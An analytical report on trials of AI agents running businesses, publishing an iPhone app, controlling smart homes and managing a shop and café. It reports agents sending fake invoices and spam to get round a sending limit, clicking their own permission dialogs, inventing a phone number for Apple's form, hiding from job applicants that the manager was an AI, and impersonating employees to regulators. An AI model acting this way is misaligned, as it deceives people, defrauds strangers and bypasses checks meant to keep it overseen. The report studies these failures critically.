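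The agents' conduct was more troubling than the loss. When an email service limited how much it could send, the agent running Qwen 3.8 used Stripe to send strangers fake invoices totaling $12,431. The agent running Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from the forum Hacker News and sent them spam. Because Qwen's agent got around one service's limit by using another, an operator who wants to prevent such messages has to restrict every account that can reach outsiders, including those meant only for taking payments.

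Qwen would have ranked first if one recipient had paid a fake invoice, because no other model earned anything. The agents were told to make as much money as possible, which gave no basis for distinguishing sales from fraud. An agent running the model Muse slept for more than 40 of the 72 hours and earned nothing, like all the others.

Three days is too short to tell whether a store can build up trade. The same objection applies to Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench, where all 15 businesses lost money in 77 hours. AI Village's agents had more time, but they also had fans who may have bought from them. None of these trials shows an agent earning a steady income from strangers online. To show that, a trial would need to run for several months, report sales to followers separately, and set spending limits that let the business survive its first weeks.

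### Publishing an app

The App Store trial avoided the problem of a friendly audience because the agent had to satisfy reviewers who didn't know about the experiment. Kapoor and colleagues published it in April 2026 as the first trial in a series called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). They chose a simple app because benchmarks had already tested whether agents can write code, and they wanted to know whether one could get through the paperwork of publishing an app.

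To publish an app through Apple, a developer has to sign it with digital certificates, prepare screenshots and a description, publish a privacy policy at a public address, answer Apple's compliance questions and respond to any objections. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, did most of its work by typing commands and used a browser for Apple's forms.

During the two rehearsals, when a command stalled because the Mac was asking for permission, the agent took a screenshot, found the "Allow" button and clicked it. This helped with the task, but a permission dialog is no safeguard if the agent can click the button. Apple blocks simulated clicks on its most sensitive dialogs, such as those for two-factor authentication, so the agent had to call a person for those.

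In the main run, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published its privacy policy, completed the forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes for $25. The whole run cost about $1,000, and nearly all the rest was spent on the ten-day wait for Apple's approval.

The agent cut its running cost during the wait from $35 an hour to $3 by giving the checks to helper agents that read less text and by keeping shorter daily notes. If it paid one of these rates throughout the 240 hours, and h is the number of hours at the higher rate, then

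35h + 3(240 − h) = 975,

which gives h ≈ 8. So the agent probably found the saving within the first day. Nobody had asked it to economise. Even at the lower rate, ten days of waiting cost $720, almost 29 times as much as building and submitting the app. The group had set the scaffold to check every five minutes, where its default is every thirty. A short program that woke the agent only when Apple sent an email would have cost next to nothing.

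### Sorting the five interventions

Kapoor and colleagues give a reason for each of their five interventions, only one of which they consider avoidable.

| What people did | Times | Cause | Avoidable by the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealt with Apple's login and security dialogs | 2 | Apple's block on simulated clicks | No |
| Approved the release of the app | 1 | Apple's policy | No |
| Restarted the scaffold after a crash | 1 | Fault in the setup | No, in the group's judgment |
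| Answered a request for credentials the agent already had | 1 | The agent lost track of them | Yes |

Whether to count the crash is debatable, as the group points out. Claude Opus 4.6 was not at fault, but someone who wants to know whether the model and scaffold together can publish an app unattended should count it as a failure, which makes two avoidable interventions.

Some of the required interventions are also easier to avoid than others. Apple's software blocks simulated clicks. The agent asked for approval before release because the group had instructed it to, in order to comply with Apple's policy, and a spammer could leave that instruction out. An operator who sorts interventions should therefore record whether software or only a rule made each one necessary, since only those required by software will slow down someone who ignores rules.

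### The invented phone number

The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, which the group discovered only when it later reviewed the logs. The number came from a range reserved for fiction, so no stranger could receive Apple's calls and the direct harm was small. But Apple's reviewers had a false answer on file, and they could not have phoned the developer if they had found something wrong.

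Kapoor and colleagues suggest that their instructions may have contributed, because the agent had been told that unnecessary requests for help would count against it. Counting interventions can reward an agent for making up an answer instead of asking for help, since only the request adds to the count. One run can't establish whether the warning had this effect. Researchers could easily test it by giving the agent a copy of Apple's form 50 times with the warning and 50 times without it, then comparing how often it makes up a number.

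### One app, four verdicts

Whether the trial succeeded depends on the criterion.

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Yes | Apple approved the app and it went on sale or download in the App Store |
| Published unaided | No | Five interventions, of which one or two were avoidable |
| Published honestly | No | A false phone number on Apple's form |
| Useful to customers | Unknown | The app works, but has visible faults and no reported users |

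The group named publication as its main criterion before the run, so it can fairly call the result a success. It wanted to find out what an agent can do under favourable conditions, and the logins and the crash hardly matter for that purpose. A company considering letting an agent handle its submissions should give more weight to the third row, because a false statement to Apple could put the company's account at risk.

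The trial provides the least evidence about the last row. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and the agent uploaded a store page image with obvious formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so approval is weak evidence of quality. A test of usefulness would have to track whether people who downloaded the app still opened it a month later. Apple also raised no objections, so the trial didn't test a large part of the job, which is understanding a rejection, fixing the app and arguing the case to a reviewer.

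### Why the group warned Apple first

The group told Apple's product security team what it had found four weeks before publishing. The practice comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the company before the public so that it can prepare a fix.

The trial tested app publishing because of concern about spam. Setting up the agent took eight hours of work and $50, which would be a nuisance for someone publishing one app. Spread over 1,000 apps, that comes to about half a minute and five cents each, on top of roughly $25 to build and submit every app. A person would still have to spend some time on logins and security dialogs, though the trial can't show how much. Kapoor and colleagues note reports that Apple's app reviews had already slowed, possibly because more developers were using coding agents, while the number of apps published remained well below its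 2016 peak.

The comparison with a security flaw is imperfect. Apple can't repair an agent's ability to fill in forms, and four weeks is a short time to redesign a review process. Other app stores face the same problem and would have learned of it only on publication. Still, the delay was very little trouble for the researchers, and it gave Apple a chance to look for similar submissions before a public account explained how to make them.

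The timing also helped keep the trial realistic. If the group had alerted Apple before submitting the app, reviewers might have examined it more closely than usual, and the approval would have been weaker evidence of how an ordinary submission fares. However, this meant that Apple's staff reviewed an experimental app without knowing it.

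## Controlling devices in a home

The App Store agent could do harm only through what it typed and published, but an agent in a home can heat a room, unlock a door or leave a cooker on, and the people it affects may be asleep. The main published tests therefore use simulated homes, where a misunderstood request can't cause physical harm.

### One request on behalf of a sleeping baby

Suppose a parent types, "The baby's asleep. Make the house comfortable for her." The agent has to turn this into commands for particular devices. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a typical set of tools. An agent can use them to list the rooms and the devices in each, read a room's temperature, humidity, brightness and dust level, send commands or schedule them for later, and ask the user questions.

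The agent first reads the state of the home. In this invented case, the nursery is at 25 °C with the air conditioner off and a lamp on. The television is playing in the living room, and the robot vacuum will start at 2 p.m.

Next, the agent interprets the request. "Comfortable" could mean cooler, darker or quieter, and "the house" could include the kitchen, where a parent needs the light. Stored preferences sometimes help. In a task from *SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, a user says "Time to sleep", and the agent has to recall that this user likes 50% humidity. But a preference stored for a parent may not suit a baby. The agent can postpone the vacuum without asking, because a wrong guess would only leave the floor dusty. It should ask about the temperature unless the parents have already given it a range.

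Suppose the parent answers 20 °C. The agent calls the air conditioner's interface to switch it on, select cooling and set the temperature to 20 °C. It switches the air conditioner on first because SimuHome follows Matter, an industry standard for how smart devices communicate, and under Matter's rules a device may have to be on before it accepts other settings.

Finally, the agent checks the effect. A confirmation shows only that the air conditioner accepted the setting. If the window is open, the nursery will still be warm despite the correct setting, so the agent has to read the room's temperature again later. The agent also has to check locks, which Amazon's smart lock interface reports as locked, unlocked or jammed. If it sends the command to lock and doesn't read the state afterwards, it may tell a parent that the door is secure when the lock is jammed.

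An evaluator can also check at the wrong moment. In SimuHome, the model GPT-4.1 often made lights change gradually over two or three seconds, although its instructions called for immediate changes. The simulator measured the brightness right away and marked these attempts as failures. When Seo and colleagues allowed a three-second delay, the model's success rate on indirect requests rose from 44% to 62%.

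### Sorting devices by the harm of an error

An agent that takes "comfortable" to mean "quiet" could turn off the television, which is harmless, or silence a smoke alarm, which could kill someone. An operator should therefore sort devices by how much harm a mistake could cause before deciding what the agent can do with them.

| Device | Harm from a wrong action | Can anyone undo it? | Harm from failing to act |
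|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Wakes someone or leaves a room dark | Yes, at once | Someone trips on the stairs |
| Thermostat | Discomfort, or danger to a baby or a frail person over several hours | The setting, but not the hours of heat or cold | The same |
| Lock | Lets an intruder in | The lock, but not a burglary | Leaves a resident outside or a door open |
| Cooker | Starts a fire | No | A pan keeps burning |
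| Alarm | Nobody hears of a fire or break-in | No, if one happens meanwhile | The house stays unprotected |

The risk depends on the action as well as the device, since switching a cooker off is usually much safer than switching it on. Commercial assistants make similar distinctions. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa can't unlock a door until the owner enables the feature, and Consumer Reports found that the owner then has to speak a PIN every time. The security company Alarm.com requires a four-digit PIN to unlock a door, open a garage or disarm an alarm, according to *Alarm.com Skill Enable secure commands*.

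A request meant to make a home safer can involve a risky step. Amazon's rules for alarm systems require a spoken code for disarming but mention none for arming. A system in "away" mode has to be disarmed before it can switch to "night" mode, so when a parent comes home and asks the assistant to arm the house for the night, the assistant must disarm it first.

Google goes further with its Gemini assistant. On its help page, it describes Gemini's home controls as a convenience and warns against relying on them where a failure to start or stop a device could injure someone. Gemini doesn't unlock doors and instead sends the user to the Google Home app. The page also lists "Set the AC to a good temperature for sleeping" as a sample request, which is close to what the parent asked.

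Refusals can also cause problems. In the Google support forum thread *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, an owner couldn't open their own garage by asking Gemini on a watch. One suggestion in moralesvicente's reply was to go back to the older Google Assistant, which still allowed it. An evaluator who counted Gemini's refusal as a prevented harm would miss both the owner's inconvenience and the suggested switch to a less restricted assistant.

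### Three agents with 99% accuracy

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. To estimate harm, an operator can multiply the number of errors of each kind by the average loss from one such error, then add the results:

expected harm = Σ (number of errors × chance that an error causes a loss × size of the loss).

In this invented example, two agents each carry out 10,000 commands and get 100 wrong. The loss for an unlocked door is based on an assumed 1% chance of a $50,000 burglary, and the loss for a cooker on an assumed 1% chance of a $500,000 fire.

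| Error | Average loss | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong lamp | $1 | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong temperature | $10 | 10 | 6 |
| Door left unlocked | $500 | 0 | 3 |
| Cooker left on | $5,000 | 0 | 1 |
| **Expected harm** | | **$190** | **$6,650** |

Agent B does 35 times as much expected harm, and four of its 100 errors account for nearly all of it.

Suppose a third agent makes 50 mistakes with lamps and refuses all 50 requests to switch the cooker off, because its instructions forbid it to touch cookers. Its accuracy is also 99%. In 48 of the refusals someone goes to the kitchen and switches the cooker off, but in the other two everybody is out and it stays on. The expected harm is $50 + 2 × $5,000 = $10,050, the highest of the three. An operator who counted only wrong actions would rank this agent first.

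The dollar figures are crude, especially for injuries, and the totals are very sensitive to the assumed chance of a fire. But even a rough calculation makes an operator consider which errors an agent made, and the main benchmarks for home agents don't report their results that way.

### What the three benchmarks measure

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can turn instructions into correct commands. *SimuHome* adds a home that changes over time, and *SMH-Bench* adds larger homes, conversations and stored preferences.

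| | HomeBench | SimuHome | SMH-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 170,000 instructions in 100 virtual homes | 600 episodes | 1,100 tasks, in homes with up to 135 devices |
| Way of working | One reply containing all commands | Reading, acting and checking with tools | Tested both ways |
| Scoring | Match with the expected commands | Final state of the home and required look-ups; a language model judges explanations | Final state, with other devices unchanged; a language model judges answers |
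| Leading result | o3-mini: 74.4% overall, 38.5% on the hardest category | GPT-5.1: 86% on explicit commands, 56–72% on feasible scheduling | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 85.2% overall, 64.0% on scheduling |
| Risky devices | Garage door and water heater, but no lock, cooker or alarm | No lock, cooker or smoke alarm | Locks and ovens, scored like lamps |

All the models in the table have successors, so current agents would probably score higher, but the weaknesses in the scoring don't depend on the model.

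HomeBench's hardest category mixes possible and impossible instructions in one request. For example, a user asks for the study lights to go off and for a change to a dehumidifier that doesn't exist. The model has to give the right command for the lights and an error code for the dehumidifier. The success rate counts a request only if every part is correct. The other measure, F1, gives partial credit. It combines precision P, the share of the model's commands that are correct, with recall R, the share of the required commands that the model gave:

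F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In this category, o3-mini had a success rate of 38.5% and an F1 score of 85.6%. The two figures are consistent because an average request has about 6.2 parts. If the model gets each part right 85.6% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 0.856^6.2, or about 38%, of whole requests. Whether a household can accept an F1 score of 85.6% depends on which parts the model misses, since an error with a cooker is more serious than an error with a lamp.

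Some failures on HomeBench are also formatting errors. These made up about a third of the errors that Li and colleagues found in GPT-4o's output. In their example, the model chose the right device and setting but put the setting in quotation marks. A real device's software might accept or reject such a command.

SMH-Bench checks for side effects by requiring every device unrelated to the request to stay unchanged. Tasks were harder in larger homes. When working with tools, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded on 85.6% of tasks in simple homes and 57.7% in the most complex one. In one failed run, a user wanted a reception room to feel welcoming. The agent used so many of its ten permitted tool calls to inspect lamps that it adjusted only one of them and never reached the air conditioning or the music.

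Its results on asking questions are perhaps the most useful for the baby's nursery. When models had to answer in one step, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted 46 times when it should have asked a question, and asked 14 times when it should have acted. GPT-5.4 acted too hastily 25 times and asked needless questions 60 times. Needless questions are the bigger nuisance with lamps, but an operator would much rather have them than hasty actions with an oven.

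### What simulated time and room conditions add

HomeBench accepts or rejects the commands as soon as the model writes them. SimuHome lets the consequences unfold. Every tenth of a second, the simulator adds the effect of each running device to the room's temperature, then moves the result slightly towards the room's baseline b, the temperature it would settle at with no device running:

new temperature = T + α × 0.1 × (b − T),

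where T already includes the devices' effects and α is 0.0002 per second. Once the air conditioner stops, half of the gap to the baseline closes in ln 2 / 0.0002 ≈ 3,470 seconds, or about 58 minutes. An agent that switches the cooling off too early can therefore find the nursery warm again before the baby wakes.

The simulator is less realistic about humidity, for which α is 0.01. Half of the gap closes in 69 seconds, but a real nursery would probably take much longer. Seo and colleagues describe their equations as a simplified model, intended to get the direction of such effects right. An agent that learned from the simulator how long to wait before checking a humidifier could check far too early in a real house.

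The simulator also scores indirect requests leniently, because it checks only whether the temperature, humidity, brightness or dust level moved in the right direction. An agent that made the nursery far too cold would pass. A stricter test would set an acceptable range. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) describes a simulation in which a language model plays the residents and operates the devices. One of the simulation's safety rules requires the temperature to stay within a set range while people are at home or asleep.

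Simulated time is most valuable for testing schedules, because the simulator can jump ahead to check whether a scheduled command worked. Suppose the parent asks the agent to turn the air conditioner off at 3 a.m. SimuHome's scheduling tool confirms that it has stored the commands, but it sends no error message if they fail at 3 a.m. This matters because agents rely heavily on error messages. In over 40% of the episodes where agents carried out explicit commands successfully, they first made an invalid call and then corrected it.

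To make up for the missing feedback, Seo and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to review its schedules. The model recovered from at most 18.5% of its failures when one device had to wait for another to finish, and from none when it had to coordinate several devices. It recovered from 55–67% when the simulator immediately reported that the commands had failed. In a real home, an operator can provide some of this feedback with ordinary software that compares each device with its schedule and reports any mismatch.

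Speed also matters. GPT-5.1 took an average of 109 seconds to handle a feasible indirect request, compared with 24 seconds for GPT-4.1. The longer wait makes little difference when cooling a nursery takes an hour, but it would be much too long for someone who has asked the agent to turn off the burner under a smoking pan.

### Impossible requests and unsafe ones

In both HomeBench and SimuHome, the only requests an agent should not carry out are impossible ones. HomeBench includes requests for devices or functions that the home doesn't have. SimuHome also includes physical limits, such as a room where every cooling device is already at full power, and contradictory times, such as a deadline before the washing machine can finish. The agent has to find the obstacle and explain it. GPT-4.1 sometimes found the obstacle but acted anyway. When a user asked it to warm the kitchen with a heat pump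 that wasn't there, it turned on the one in the living room.

An agent can carry out a request to heat an oven in an empty house, so neither kind of test covers it. SMH-Bench includes ovens. In one task, a user asks the agent to heat up lunch, and the agent has to ask for how long. But the benchmark doesn't require the agent to find out whether anyone is at home, and it has no category for unsafe requests. HomeBench's introduction warns about unlocked doors and kitchen appliances, but its list of devices includes no lock or cooker.

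Other tests do cover dangerous requests. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a simulated home in which users ask an agent to disable carbon monoxide detectors or to harass a tenant through the heating and other controls. An operator needs both kinds of test, along with harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones, such as turning off a detector to replace it.

### The Home Assistant trial

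Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, went beyond simulation by connecting agents to Home Assistant, free software for running smart homes. First they tested six models on 250 requests from HomeBench's hardest category. They compared a plain model, a model with automatically improved instructions, and two kinds of agent that act in repeated steps, ReAct and Reflexion. ReAct alternates between reasoning, acting and observing. Reflexion also writes notes on its mistakes.

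A Grok model with improved instructions had the best F1 score, 89.9%. F1 gives partial credit, so this score isn't comparable with the 38.5% success rate in HomeBench. With about six parts per request, it would correspond to fully completing very roughly half of the requests. Working in repeated steps lowered the scores of most models.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 write 50 cases about recovering from failures, a topic the other home benchmarks largely neglect. They checked each case themselves. The cases fall into ten categories, including power cuts, conflicting sensor readings, failed software updates and life safety. The researchers used half of the cases for training, and scores on the other 25 ranged from 33% to 49%.

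Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez's figures don't establish that agents working in repeated steps do better than plain models at recovery, though they conclude this and recommend using such agents for it. Averaged over the six models, ReAct scored 43.5%, the plain models 43.4% and Reflexion 42.3%, and individual scores had margins of error of 5 to 10 percentage points.

The results are even weaker evidence about life safety. If the 25 cases were spread evenly over the ten categories, only two or three concerned it, and they have no separate score. Even if an agent got all three right, its failure rate could plausibly be as high as 63%. F1 is also a poor measure for emergencies because it weights every command equally. If the right response to a gas leak has four commands and an agent gives three of them and no others, its F1 score is 86% whether it forgot to close the gas valve or to switch on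 the hall light.

For the live part, the researchers set up a home with some real devices, such as a smart light, and dummy devices that existed only in software. They gave the agent a temporary access key that a person could cancel at any time, and blocked it from the operating system and the network settings. The agent switched lights on and off, reported the state of devices and wrote working automations. When the researchers asked it for information from a blocked area, it tried to get it with the tools it had, and failed.

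The live trial sensibly left out all critical devices, but it therefore provides the least evidence about the devices where an error would do the most harm. Switching on a lamp shows that the agent can operate Home Assistant, but not how it would handle a jammed lock. The researchers don't report how many commands they tried, so we can't estimate even a rough failure rate for lamps.

### Homes with people in them

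An occupied home has noises, visitors and people who change settings by hand. Messages from outside can also steer a home assistant if it mistakes them for its user's commands. *PromptShield Home* (2026) tests defences against this with 19 scenes, most of which two researchers acted out and filmed in a real residence. Several scenes come in pairs that differ in one important respect, such as a real fall and a yoga pose, or an empty room and an occupied one. The test scores safety and usefulness separately. However, the people in the scenes were following a script rather than going about their daily lives.

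Commercial assistants run in ordinary homes. In spring 2026, Google was offering its Gemini for Home voice assistant as an early-access product, and the release notes list a fix for a fault that confused morning and evening when users set alarms (Google, 2026). The same confusion in a heating schedule could leave a nursery cold all night. Release notes can show what kinds of mistakes happen in occupied homes, but readers can't work out how often they happen without the number of requests.

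### From a simulation to a supervised lock

An operator can combine these methods in four stages, using the same requests in each so that any difference in the results comes from the new conditions.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nothing | Misread requests, failed schedules, responses to rare emergencies |
| Dummy devices | The control software and its permissions | Commands to the wrong device, gaps in the restrictions |
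| Harmless real devices | Lamps, blinds and a fan | Delays, lost connections, people changing settings by hand |
| Supervised critical devices | A thermostat, then a lock, cooker or alarm | Jammed bolts, faulty sensors, mistakes under real conditions |

The simulation should include locks, cookers and alarms from the start, because it is the only stage where an agent can safely make thousands of mistakes with them. With dummy devices, the operator can send a false jam signal from a lock, or make two thermometers show different temperatures, and see whether the agent notices. The third stage needs the household's agreement and a wall switch that always overrides the agent.

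In the last stage, the safeguards have to work without relying on the agent. In the nursery, ordinary software keeps the thermostat within the range the parents set, and a separate thermometer alerts them if the temperature goes outside it. A person stands beside the cooker with a switch that cuts its power. The first lock the agent controls is on an inner door. A second smoke alarm, which the agent can't access, stays on throughout.

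Supervised tests can't prove that serious errors are rare. An operator needs about 3,000 unlocking requests without an error to support a limit of 0.1% on the error rate, according to the zero-failure bound. A household that makes two requests a day would take just over four years to reach that number, and any change of model would restart the count. The operator can let the agent lock the door freely much sooner, while still requiring a PIN to unlock it. The operator can also keep silencing a smoke alarm off the agent's list of tools permanently, since a resident who is at home can press the button.

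## Running a shop and a café with employees and the public

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. In each, an agent hired people, gave them instructions and served anyone who walked in, whereas most of the home agents controlled simulated devices for simulated residents. When it announced the shop, the company explained that "running vending machines is too easy" for the latest models (quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*).

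The company's record gives that claim little support, because its real machines had struggled to make a profit even with human help. On Hacker News, one commenter pointed to high scores on the simulated Vending-Bench, and another objected that the company had not publicly shown the same success with real machines. A better reason for moving on is that a vending machine has no staff, so running one doesn't test how an agent behaves as a boss.

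### Opening Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in Cow Hollow, an upscale part of San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. It told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and phone. The shop, Andon Market, sells books, candles, prints and games.

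KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. They also said they didn't expect the business to be lucrative (SFist, 2026). Profit was therefore the agent's goal but not a real test of the trial, because operators learn little from a loss they already expected.

Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. According to RetailWire, it didn't tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. Luna said that disclosing this in the job listing would confuse candidates and put off good ones before they had read about the role. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* similarly says Luna withheld this when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring. Some applicants may therefore have discussed a job without knowing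 that their manager would be an AI.

Luna's stated reason makes this more informative than an ordinary omission, because it shows that Luna considered whether to disclose that it was an AI and decided based on what would help the shop recruit. An evaluator who saw only the fully staffed shop would have counted the hiring as a success.

Luna then failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day. In the first weeks it also placed large, unnecessary orders, including too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF* describes a visit that month, when the store had few customers and two employees with little to do.

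### A worker late for 17 of 23 shifts

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired anyone. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee was then late for 17 of 23 shifts. At that rate, the third late arrival would come after about four shifts (3 × 23/17 ≈ 4.1), and the first warning would be due then unless the employee had good excuses.

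But Luna had lost track of the handbook. It formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. The employee opened the shop 68 minutes late on one shift when working alone.

Reports differ on how lenient the agent, Luna, was about the lateness. Stan and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describe months of escalating warnings and extra training, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) says Luna routinely forgave it. The six records and 11 omissions fit either account.

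*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) also describes problems besides lateness. Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew the approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Another time, Luna told the employee to "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

The dismissal took several steps, and people started and finished the process:

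1. Andon Labs told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit".
2. Luna reviewed the handbook and recommended a formal warning.
3. A member of Andon Labs' staff told it that the employee had already received warnings and prompted it further.
4. Luna recommended dismissal.
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

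Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports the change from a warning to dismissal. Pirate Wires (2026) adds that Luna thought the news should come in a conversation, so a person had to deliver it.

Luna's first, more lenient recommendation was what the handbook required if the employee had no earlier warnings. Once Luna learned of the warnings, the next step in the handbook was dismissal. This suggests that Luna could apply the policy and that its main problem was remembering the policy and the employee's history.

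The wording of the prompt weakens that conclusion. A manager who asks whether someone is "really the right fit" is usually hinting at the answer, and Luna changed its recommendation after more prompting from the same source. Andon Labs could test the effect of the hint by giving copies of the agent the handbook and the full attendance record. The company could then ask half of the copies only what the handbook requires, ask the other half the original question, and compare the recommendations.

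The company replayed the case with other models and, according to The Star, concluded that the most advanced would have reached the same verdict and that weaker ones would have hesitated more. A replay that keeps the original prompts can't show whether a better model would have remembered the handbook unaided, and it may reward a model for following a hint in them.

Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human manager would have dismissed the worker much sooner, which fits what happened in the shop, where the agent was too slow to act. He also warned that developers are training models to be more ruthless in pursuing goals, which could make giving them this power a mistake. That warning is a forecast, and one dismissal of a very unreliable worker is no evidence for it.

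Luna had just recommended dismissing someone as unreliable, but it was less careful about the replacement. Barmann reports that it quickly recommended a candidate who was possibly under-qualified and had missed the first scheduled interview.

Sources disagree about which model made these decisions. Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Luna started with, but The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8. By December a tablet in the shop was displaying "Claude Fable 5.2". The shop has therefore run on at least two models and probably three, so its record can't be credited to any one of them.

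### The September visit and the shop's finances

In September, an SFGate reporter visited Andon Market on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers, according to the reporter's article, which Slashdot quotes. The reporter wanted an Olipop soft drink, but the human clerk wasn't allowed to sell it. The reporter had to order from Luna by telephone, and Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. When a clerk spoke to *IEEE Spectrum* about an hour into a shift, two customers had come in. Both had taken free pins and stickers, but neither had bought anything.

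Screens in the shop showed that $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained, but the $40,000 fall probably understates the loss. SFGate reported that revenue was far below the cost of running the model. Werchota, in *AI Neanderthal*, gives the rent as $7,500 a month, which comes to $37,500 over five months. The opening hours on Andon Market's website total 56 a week, so one clerk at an assumed $20 an hour would cost about $24,000 more over the same period.

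Rent and a single clerk therefore come to about $62,000, before stock, the mural and the model. If the balance included both, the shop would have needed a gross profit of at least $145 a day, which is hard to reconcile with what the visitors saw. A visitor wrote on Hacker News that the displayed results leave out rent and wages. If so, the full loss by September was closer to $100,000 than to $40,000, although some of it was the one-time expense of fitting out and stocking a new shop.

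The latest figure, $26,247.21, appears without explanation on a button on the shop's tablet, in a photo in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* from 2 December 2026. If this is the remaining balance, it fell by almost $34,000 in less than three months, much faster than before. If it is total sales since April, sales have averaged roughly $110 a day.

### The Stockholm café

The second agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and went live on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that Andon Labs told it to try to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself but ask for new tools if it needed them.

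Much of the setup went well. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes how Mona read the lease and listed tasks in order of priority, including registering a food business, obtaining the landlord's approvals and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts and got permits for food handling and outdoor seating. It advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed, turned down applicants it considered under-qualified for speciality coffee, and hired two baristas.

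The permits also led to two of the trial's more serious failures. According to *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona drew its first permit sketch without having seen the street outside, so officials received a plan based on guesswork. PYMNTS reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. An official who replied would have thought a particular barista had written the message, and that barista might have had to answer for statements made by software.

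Ordering was a constant problem. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. A barista had to come in on a day off to receive one delivery at 5 a.m. Mona also wasted $106 in delivery fees by placing ten separate orders with a supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours. Willison's extracts from Andon Labs' account also describe emails marked "EMERGENCY" sent to suppliers. A supplier may drop other work to deal with such a message, and the café's accounts don't show that disruption.

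Other orders made no sense in that kitchen. Mona bought 120 eggs although the café has no stove. Because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

### Sales, setup costs and trading losses

In its first two weeks the café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,659 or $333 a day. Mona had negotiated two unusual deals. A customer paid $952 for 300 codes that people could exchange for free coffee, or about $3.17 a cup, and a startup paid $317 to advertise by having a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both payments, they make up 27% of it. The first deal commits the café to making up to 300 more coffees for no further payment.

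Some of the ordinary sales may not last either. A student told Euronews (2026) that they had come to see what it is like to have an AI manager. Business Today, by contrast, claims that most customers have no idea an AI is in charge. This is hard to believe of a café with a large screen describing the experiment and a phone for talking to Mona, both of which appear in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*

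Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left by the time of an Associated Press report in May. The remaining budget shows how long the café can keep going, but not how much it loses by trading. Suppose a café starts with $20,000, pays a $13,000 deposit that the landlord would normally return at the end of the lease, and spends $1,000 on setup. If it has $5,000 left a month later, its balance has fallen by $15,000, but its trading loss is only $1,000.

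Working out Mona's trading result would mean subtracting the wages, ingredients, rent, deliveries and model costs for those weeks from the sales. Sales of $333 a day were not much to cover all of these.

| | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Open a shop with $100,000 and make a profit | Set up a café and run it profitably |
| Human role | Sign the lease, employ the staff, handle goods, approve and carry out the dismissal | Sign the lease, make and serve coffee, point out bad orders |
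| Result | Still trading in December; $60,000 shown in September, with no profit | $4,659 in sales in two weeks; under $5,000 of the budget left in May |
| Main failures | Forgot its attendance policy; hid from some applicants that it was an AI | Missed order deadlines; wrote to regulators in employees' names |

### Lost memory, poor judgement or missing tools

These failures need different repairs. One way to tell them apart is to give the agent the fact it lacked and see whether it then decides well. Luna passed this test when given the handbook, though the leading question leaves some doubt about the result. Lost memory may also explain why Mona ordered thousands of unneeded gloves.

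Mona failed the same test with the eggs. When the baristas explained that they had no stove, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also misjudged what the equipment could do, so a list of the kitchen's equipment would not have been enough. The canned tomatoes look like poor judgement too, since Mona knew they were for fresh sandwiches.

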